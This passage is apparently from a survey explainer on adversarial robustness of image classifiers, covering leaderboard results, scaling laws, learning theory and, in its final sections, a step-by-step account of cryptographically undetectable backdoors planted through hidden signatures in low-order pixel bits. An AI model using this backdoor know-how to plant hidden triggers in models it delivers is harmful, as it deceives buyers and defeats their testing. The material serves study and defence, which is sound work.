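| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 87.14% / 44.04% (2017) | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 90.83% / 69.24% (2019) | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | no entry from 2017 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, so adversarial training makes a large difference. But the three rows are not directly comparable, because the budgets differ. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of about 1.7 in ℓ2 length, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ImageNet test allows half the ℓ∞ budget of the CIFAR-10 test.

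The leading ℓ2 and ImageNet models both use MeanSparse, and Bunzel's figures for them come from AutoAttack alone, so a tailored attack might lower those figures. The ImageNet figure does not depend much on MeanSparse, though. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that an adversarially trained model of the same type, Swin-L, reached 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without MeanSparse. They used a sample of 1,000 images, so their figure could be off by about three percentage points.

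Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 points for ImageNet and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no published accuracy existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap narrowed to 14.0 points for CIFAR-100 and grew slightly to 7.9 points for CIFAR-10.

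The gap is larger against the best ordinary model of any design, which reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The leading robust model, at 93.68%, makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images. A provider who quotes only the robust model's two scores omits this loss of accuracy.

### What drove the gains

Larger networks helped mainly when they had more training data. In a group of related RobustBench entries from October 2020, without extra images, a 34-layer network at 20 times the standard width reached 56.82% robust accuracy, and a 70-layer network at 16 times the standard width reached 57.14%. Adding real images raised the 70-layer network to 65.87%. With extra images, it beat a 28-layer network at 10 times the standard width by about three points.

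Real images that match a particular data set are scarce, so researchers turned to images made by diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained the 70-layer network on 50 million images from a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% accuracy on unaltered images. In 2021, a network of the same size had reached 66.10% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images.

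The quality of the generated images seems to matter as well as their number. With the 28-layer network, Wang and colleagues used a fifth as many images as the 2021 entry but scored about four points higher, at 67.31%. Other parts of the training recipe also changed, so better images may not account for the whole difference.

More data also means longer training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current CIFAR-10 leader on 500 million samples, the equivalent of 10,000 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. The samples came largely from a set of 300 million different generated images. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than Wang and colleagues' best model, which was trained on both real and generated images.

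Extra data played a much smaller part on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models Bunzel examined used none. Newer network designs, stronger image augmentation and longer training brought most of the progress there. In the comparison by Reznik and colleagues, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million weights scored 42.2% under AutoAttack, and a Swin-L with 196.5 million weights scored 62.3%. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the network from that of the training.

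### Can more computing close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether even larger networks and data sets would solve CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by using seven versions of the generator, and measured it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A lower FID means the generated images resemble the real ones more closely, and zero is a perfect match. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the experiment measured the value of new data.

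They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images under attack. For perfect data, one version of it is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither changes E, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. When the generated images are imperfect, B and E are multiplied by powers of (1 + FID), so poor data makes the remaining loss higher. The formula accurately predicted results on two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

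It also showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their computing budgets. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' reached 71.59%, about one point more than theirs, with the same amount of training computation. Training with a larger computing budget gave the current record of 73.71%.

Further gains appear to require far more computing. The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect data and unlimited computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching their figure for human performance, also about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of up to a billion. It also assumes the same training method and network family, and a better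 method could change it.

### Are people any better?

To understand the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered images and later the originals, and their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered images. If they labelled all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling predicted by the fitted curves.

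The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fit the picture. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the model. In the rest, no object was clear. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits, where a norm budget allowed changes that altered the true answer. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the gap to 100%, but the model still makes many errors that people would not.

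The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from three people who worked on the project. It also depends on which model the attack targeted, because attacking a different model would produce different images and perhaps a different human score. Bartoldson and colleagues also noted that nobody had attacked the human labellers directly. The images were altered to fool the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

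Later work suggests that robust models' class boundaries still differ from people's. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet models and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels for a share of the pictures. Each model's choices matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to set it against another model, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

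The pictures were chosen to expose disagreement, so these numbers do not apply to ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Higher robust accuracy evidently does not guarantee that a model will agree with people about what a picture shows.

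By April 2026, no model had beaten the 2024 record on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and in July Bunzel noted that the newest model anywhere on RobustBench was also from 2024. Progress on the public tests has slowed, as predicted from the fitted curves, but fewer researchers may also be submitting models.

### Counting how often a model fails

A buyer may care less about the worst possible change than about how often ordinary disturbances cause errors. Probabilistic robustness measures this. For an input x with correct label y, it is

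PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is a random change within the budget. The tester has to choose how to draw the random changes, and the result depends on that choice. If 1% of the changes fool the model, the input scores 0.99. Under the worst-case measure, the same input counts as a complete failure.

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench, the source of the earlier comparison of training times, mainly to study probabilistic robustness. They argue that this measure suits many applications better than worst-case robustness, because users often need only to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. The benchmark covers 229 models trained on seven data sets and compares adversarial training with methods designed to raise probabilistic robustness directly, such as training on random noise.

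Adversarial training usually improved both measures. Most methods that targeted random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but they protected less well against the worst change. A high probabilistic score is thus useful evidence of how a model handles noisy cameras or data-entry errors, but little evidence of how it handles an attacker who searches for a failure.

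Probabilistic robustness is even less informative about a failure that someone planted. Suppose a trigger works only when 20 specific colour values each shift by an exact amount, and the budget allows 17 shifts for each value. A uniformly random change sets off the trigger with probability 17⁻²⁰, or about one in 4 × 10²⁴. If the model makes no other errors near that image, its probabilistic robustness differs from 1 only in the 25th decimal place, yet anyone who knows the trigger can fool the model every time. AutoAttack could also miss the trigger if the gradient contains no information about it, so a model with a planted failure could keep its place on the leaderboard.

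## Why do honestly trained models still fail?

The record CIFAR-10 model gets about a quarter of test images wrong under attack, although nobody sabotaged it. Researchers have several explanations. The training set may be too small, robustness may conflict with accuracy, or finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. The trainer may also have chosen the wrong perturbation budget, or the model may have learned a different concept from the one people use. A buyer who wants a better model needs to know which explanation applies, because extra spending helps with only some of them.

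### How much data robustness needs

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images without learning to resist attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalise.

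They studied an artificial task to find out whether some tasks need more data for robustness, whatever the training method. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus random noise. The vector θ, which the learner does not know, has d coordinates of typical size 1. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), so in high dimensions it is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate. Even so, the learner can get a linear classifier with at most 1% error from a single labelled example, by using yx as the weights.

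The worst-case formula for linear classifiers explains why this classifier is not robust. Its margin on a new input is about d. Because the weights contain the noise from the one training example, their absolute values add up to roughly σd. An attacker can therefore lower the margin by about εσd, and succeeds once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. Up to a constant, resisting a budget of ε therefore takes

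n ≈ ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number, times a constant, is enough for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. Below about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. So ordinary learning needs one example here, while robust learning at a fixed budget needs a number that grows roughly with √d. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples that number.

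The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial task, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave it close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

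The formula assumes Gaussian data, and photographs are not Gaussian, so it cannot predict how many photographs a trainer needs. But when Schmidt and colleagues added training data from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The later gains from generated images also suggest that a shortage of data was limiting robustness.

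### Training for too long

Longer training on a fixed data set eventually makes a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the standard PGD training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images, measured under PGD, peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust loss on the training images fell throughout.

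| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES had seemed much better than PGD training, with 56.6% accuracy under attack. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training did just as well when stopped at the right time, and that TRADES itself fell to 49.4% when trained to the end. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. A provider would have to use separate held-out images.

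Other common remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images, did no better than stopping training early. Larger networks overfitted too. Only adding unlabelled images improved on early stopping, and even then robustness varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) sometimes improved robustness with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*). On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES model's accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and cut the gap between training and test robustness from 33 points to 8. It did not help plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack went from 43.5% to 43.1%.

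### What the 2026 theory settles

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robustness needs more data on one particular distribution. Learning theorists have studied the worst case over all distributions. In PAC learning, the standard framework, the learner receives m random examples and must return a classifier that, with high probability, has a small error. How many examples it needs depends on the VC dimension v of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class is perfect, ordinary learning needs about v/α examples to reach error α.

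Robust learning used to look much harder. An idealised form of adversarial training picks the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training set under attack. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that this method can fail however much data it has, even when v is 1. They also found a more complicated method that always works, but the number of examples their guarantee required could grow exponentially with v.

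*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a number proportional to v. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result and found the best possible rate for cases where no classifier in the class is perfect. In the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make.

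Both methods use bagging. The learner draws many random subsets of the training data, runs idealised adversarial training on each, and lets the resulting classifiers vote on every input. Each classifier may have its own weak points, but an attacker needs a single altered input that fools at least half of them to fool the vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each training example in turn and check whether an attacker could alter it to fool the vote of classifiers trained on the rest. They prove that this can happen for at most 60v examples, however large the training set is. Each classifier is trained on a random subset that includes each example with probability 1/2, and it can be wrong on an altered version of a training example only if its subset left that example out. It can therefore be wrong on r particular examples only if its subset left out all r, which happens for only one subset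 in 2^r. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of different error patterns, so there are too few subsets to account for many errors.

This is consistent with the result for Gaussian data, where ordinary learning needs only one example and robust learning needs about √d in d dimensions. The new guarantee covers the worst distribution, where ordinary learning already needs many examples and robustness multiplies that number by at most a constant factor. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the guarantee requires on the order of d examples, which is well above √d.

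The theorems are still far from a practical method for training neural networks. They assume that the trainer finds exactly the classifier that performs best under attack, which nobody can do for a large network. A large network's VC dimension can also far exceed the number of training images, and then the bound gives no useful guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave turning the idea into a better form of adversarial training for future work.

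### Does robustness cost accuracy?

On some tasks, no amount of data gives both high accuracy and high robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

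An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that together they look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can do well both on unaltered inputs and under attack. On about 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, and the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the features disagree on 95% of inputs, and there the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the unaltered ones where the features disagree, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its robust accuracy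 to 19%. A classifier with 96% accuracy on unaltered inputs can reach at most 76% under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images. With few training examples, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, but with more data the robust models were less accurate than the ordinary ones.

Yang and colleagues replied that standard image sets lack the overlap that causes the conflict in the artificial task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move two images towards each other by a total of only 0.063, which is too little to make them meet. MNIST, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet gave similar results once the researchers set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

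They then proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier chooses the class that contains the possible image nearest to the input. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. However, the proof uses every possible image in each class, which no trainer has. It also assumes that the gap measured in the data sets holds for images outside them.

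*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, that the artificial task's attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the features as a whole often fit the other label better, so the attacker has changed the evidence for the label as well as the classifier's answer.

Later results on image benchmarks fit the view of Yang and colleagues. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is both more accurate on unaltered images and more robust than the one from 2017. In other kinds of data, the classes may overlap. Two loan applicants can submit almost identical forms, and one may repay while the other defaults. So the argument of Tsipras and colleagues could apply to a bank's classifier even if it does not apply to photographs of cats and trucks.

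### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data is sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too long. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with this problem from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a longer string of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The classifier has to decide whether a string came from coin flips or from that generator.

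That generator uses a number N, the product of two large secret primes. It turns the seed into a perfect square modulo N, repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, and outputs whether each result is odd or even. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its output quickly, but under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is standard in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing without them.

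A very robust classifier exists for this task because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. A random string almost certainly differs from every one of them in a large share of its bits, so small changes cannot turn a random string into a generated one, or the reverse. The number of examples needed to identify the classifier is only proportional to the number of bits in N. But an efficient learner fails, because learning it from examples would break the cryptographic assumption.

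The task so far is hard to learn even without an attacker, so Bubeck and colleagues added one coordinate that reveals the label. An efficient learner can now reach high accuracy by reading that coordinate, but an attacker can overwrite it, and robust accuracy stays close to chance.

The theorem proves that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues list three other possibilities: a robust classifier may not exist, the data may be insufficient, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Image recognition cannot be as hard as their task, because adversarial training already does far better than chance on CIFAR-10.

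The computation required can also limit bagging. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that relies on idealised adversarial training must run it up to 2^(v+1) − 1 times, or 2,047 times when v is 10. With fewer runs, its robust error on some tasks exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, three runs are enough. But many natural classes need far fewer runs than this worst case. For linear classifiers, the number grows only in proportion to v, and a provider can do all the runs at the same time.

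### Protection against the wrong changes

A model can be robust within its budget and still fail under changes that the budget does not cover. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 0.5, or about 128/255, which is 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Conversely, shifting every colour value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but goes well beyond the ℓ2 budget. Robustness within one budget therefore does not guarantee robustness within the other.

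Tsipras and colleagues' task shows how large the difference can be. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can reverse the strong feature, which takes a change of just over 1. To fool the averaging classifier, the attacker has to spread the same budget over 10,000 weak features, which moves their average by 0.015, half its typical value. With the numbers used above, the accuracies are as follows.

| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | ℓ2 budget 1.5 |
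|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of weak features | over 99% | under 1% | about 93% |

Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ budget would favour the classifier that fails completely under the ℓ2 attack. One response is to train against several kinds of change at once. Rice and colleagues mention work on this from 2019, including a paper by Tramèr and Boneh. Each added kind extends the protection, but an attacker may still use one the trainer left out.

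A larger budget in the same norm can itself cause errors, as it did for the certified digit classifier that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested. Its budget of 0.4 per pixel is too large because the two closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, as Yang and colleagues measured. The image halfway between them is within 0.4 of both. A model gives that image only one label, so it cannot be robust at this budget on both digits. At 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used, no two differently labelled training digits are close enough to cause this conflict.

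### Learning the wrong concept

Adversarial training constrains a model only near its training images. Far from them, the model may classify many images as cats that no person would. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that this is the main cause of adversarial examples. If the images that a network confidently calls "cat" fill most of the space of possible images, every image of a dog is close to one of them.

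To explore this set, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network was more than 90% confident in the chosen class. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images spread out in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. It equals 1 if all the images lie on a line and 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, if they spread equally in every direction.

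The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust were at about 250. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where the ratio was more than 130,000, out of 150,528 dimensions, for an ordinarily trained network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the generated images looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer, in the classes with the lowest ratios.

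Salvatore and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case in which each class is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. This supports their explanation, but the evidence from real networks is a correlation, and the method may produce part of it. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the images keep nearly all the spread of the noise, and the ratio must be high. Robust networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme set of images for them than for ordinary networks.

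The comparison with people is indirect too. The figure of 10 describes photographs in a data set, but people would also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with added noise. Reznik and colleagues tested people directly and found that four robust ImageNet models predicted people's choices no better than guessing. The generated pictures came from eight classes, such as lions and race cars, and did not have to stay within a norm budget of any real photograph. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because even when people said they were certain, the models agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of other participants agreed with them at least 92.6% of the time.

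The choice of pictures did not force this result either, since in a simulation, a model that matched the average person's judgements would have scored at least 85.5% on pictures designed to set it against another model. Among the 17 models that played no part in making the pictures, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people. All of these models used one kind of threat model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The pictures also lie outside that budget, so the results do not contradict any claim that the models are robust within it.

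### What more money could fix

More money helps most when a lack of data limits robustness. A provider can collect or generate more images and train longer, as was done for the record CIFAR-10 model. Preventing robust overfitting is cheap because it takes only some held-out images and regular attacks on them during training. Bagging would multiply the cost of training, and nobody yet knows how much it would help large networks. The curves fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that the returns from scaling up the current method shrink quickly.

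If classes overlap, more examples of the same kind will not separate them. A bank might separate them better by collecting more information about each applicant, although that changes the task and gives an attacker more to alter. Faster computers would not defeat the cryptographic construction either, because slightly longer primes would offset the extra speed.

The buyer has to choose the perturbation budget. Paying people to label altered inputs can show that the budget is too large, and testing other kinds of change can show what it leaves out, but training harder within the wrong budget will fix neither problem. It is less clear whether spending more can bring a model's concepts closer to people's. Salvatore and colleagues saw a few signs of this in the most robust networks, but Reznik and colleagues' results on 17 models give no reason to expect it from higher robustness scores alone.

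## Can a provider hide an adversarial example behind every input?

A dishonest provider can deliver a model that does as well as an honestly trained one on every practical robustness test, yet has an adversarial example next to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for any training method, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Only the holder of a secret key can find the planted examples. The proof covers buyers who test the model only by running it, but a buyer who also reads the weights may notice the mechanism.

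### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definitions compare two ways of producing a model. Train is the method that the buyer ordered, such as PGD training. It takes examples from the buyer's data and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

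The number γ is the largest change that Activate may make, so it serves as the perturbation budget. If h̃ labels x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example for h̃. All the algorithms must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter n. A larger n makes the backdoor harder for outsiders to find or use.

The provider also needs h̃ to look like h. Let A be any efficient test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

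| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. A test that raises the alarm on 3% of honest models will also raise it on 3% of backdoored ones, up to a difference too small to measure.

Black-box undetectability means that no efficient test succeeds if it can only query the model. White-box undetectability means that none succeeds even with the model's full description, including its weights. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the buyer can see, whereas in a threat model they describe what the attacker can see.

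Either kind of undetectability ensures that the backdoored model h̃ is accurate. The bank's check on held-out applications is an efficient test, so if h̃ did noticeably worse than h, the bank could use the check to tell them apart. Backdoored inputs must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### A first version with a secret checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that needs no cryptography. The provider trains a network N honestly and adds a small checker alongside it that tests whether the input meets a secret condition. If it does, the combined model outputs the answer encoded in one chosen coordinate of the input. Otherwise, it outputs N's answer.

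The provider sets the condition by dividing the input's coordinates into n groups and drawing a secret random bit for each group. In the original version, a coordinate counts as 1 if it is zero or positive and as 0 if it is negative. A group passes if it has an odd number of 1s and its secret bit is 1, or an even number of 1s and its secret bit is 0. The input meets the condition only if every group passes.

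Flipping a coordinate's sign keeps its size, but changing 0.8 to −0.8 is a shift of 1.6, which would exceed most perturbation budgets. For pictures, the provider can instead use whether pixel values are odd or even. Suppose the secret bits require the sums of three pixel pairs, (120, 37), (64, 201) and (18, 90), to be odd, even and odd. The sums are 157, 265 and 108, so the first pair passes and the other two fail. Raising 64 to 65 and 18 to 19 makes all three pass, and each change is only 1/255 of the pixel range.

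With three groups, one picture in eight would pass by accident. With n groups, the chance that a given input passes is 2⁻ⁿ. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as 2,048 for n, but even with 128 groups the chance is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. A tester who sent a trillion inputs would have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁷ of setting off the checker. Earlier answers would not help the tester, because until an input passes, every answer comes from N and contains no information about the secret bits. The provider knows the bits, and to make an input pass needs to change at most one coordinate in each group, plus one to choose the answer.

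Ordinary network units can together reproduce any logical circuit, including the checker and the switch that chooses between the checker's answer and N's. For example, a unit that adds two bits and outputs 1 if the total reaches 2 tests whether both are 1.

In this version, anyone who reads the network can see the secret bits. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because someone who knows the groups can take a single altered picture, note which sums are odd and which are even, and change any other picture to match. A provider that sold altered loan applications would reveal the secret to its first customer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem with any backdoor that a single secret value activates, and solves it with digital signatures, as Goldwasser and colleagues do.

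### What digital signatures add

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from a particular sender. The sender generates two keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The sender uses the signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, from the message. Anyone with the verification key can then check whether the signature matches the message. For example, a phone can hold a software company's verification key and refuse any update without a valid signature. The phone's owner can read that key but cannot use it to sign an update.

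The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of his choice. The construction needs a slightly stronger guarantee, that he also can't produce a new signature on a message he has already seen signed.

In the second version of the backdoor, the provider treats each input as three parts, (w, y, σ). The part σ has room for a signature of n bits, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. In a picture, σ and y could be the lowest bits of n + 1 chosen colour values. The backdoored classifier is

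h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To change the answer on an input, the key-holder sets y to 0 for the answer +1 or to 1 for −1, signs (w, y) with the signing key, which is the backdoor key, and writes the signature into σ. Since w stays the same, at most n + 1 bits change. The model contains only the verification key.

Black-box undetectability follows by contradiction. Suppose an efficient tester could distinguish h̃ from h by sending queries. The two classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the tester must at some point send an input that has one. A forger could therefore run the tester, answer its queries with h, and use the verification key to check each query until he found one with a valid signature. Nobody gave the tester that signature, so it is a forgery. If the signature scheme is secure, no such tester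 exists.

The same reasoning gives a stronger result. Even a tester who has the complete description of h̃, including the verification key, cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from h, although he may be able to see that it contains a checker.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because recovering the primes appears to be very hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call this assumption the minimal cryptographic assumption. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they don't, no digital signature is secure, including those that protect software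 updates.

### Why customers cannot copy the backdoor

Signatures also make the backdoor non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two attackers who each try to produce two inputs that lie close together but get different answers. Both have the backdoored model, but only the first can ask the key-holder to alter many inputs of his choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access improves the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

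The definition compares attackers because the model may also have natural adversarial examples. Anyone might find those, so requiring the first attacker to find none would be too strict. That attacker also may not submit an altered input that the key-holder gave him. Otherwise he could pair it with a slightly different neighbour and claim a success that was not his own.

The proof shows that the second attacker can recreate the first one's advantage. He generates his own signing and verification keys, puts the verification key into a copy of the model and signs as many inputs as he likes. He then runs the first attacker's method on this copy. Any new pair of inputs it produces cannot depend on a valid signature, because that would require forging one. The pair must therefore give a natural adversarial example, which also works on the original model.

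This lets Snoogle, the provider that sells altered loan applications, charge every customer, not just the first. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so it doesn't work on anyone else's. If a customer gives his altered application to the bank, the bank can't use it to make another.

### How large the change is

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tried a signature backdoor on image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the picture and ran a signature checker alongside a ResNet-18. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit easily in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values.

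Changing the lowest bit moves a colour value by 1/255, an eighth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. Even if all 512 signature bits and an answer bit change, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most √513 / 255, or about 0.09, well within the usual budget of 0.5. A backdoor this small therefore fits within both standard CIFAR-10 threat models.

The backdoored model correctly classified 92.29% of CIFAR-10 test images without a valid signature in the right place and 0.80% with one. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. Ngo and colleagues departed from the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues by signing a short text and the picture's label, but not the rest of the picture. Anyone who obtained one signed picture could therefore copy its lowest bits onto another and set off the checker again.

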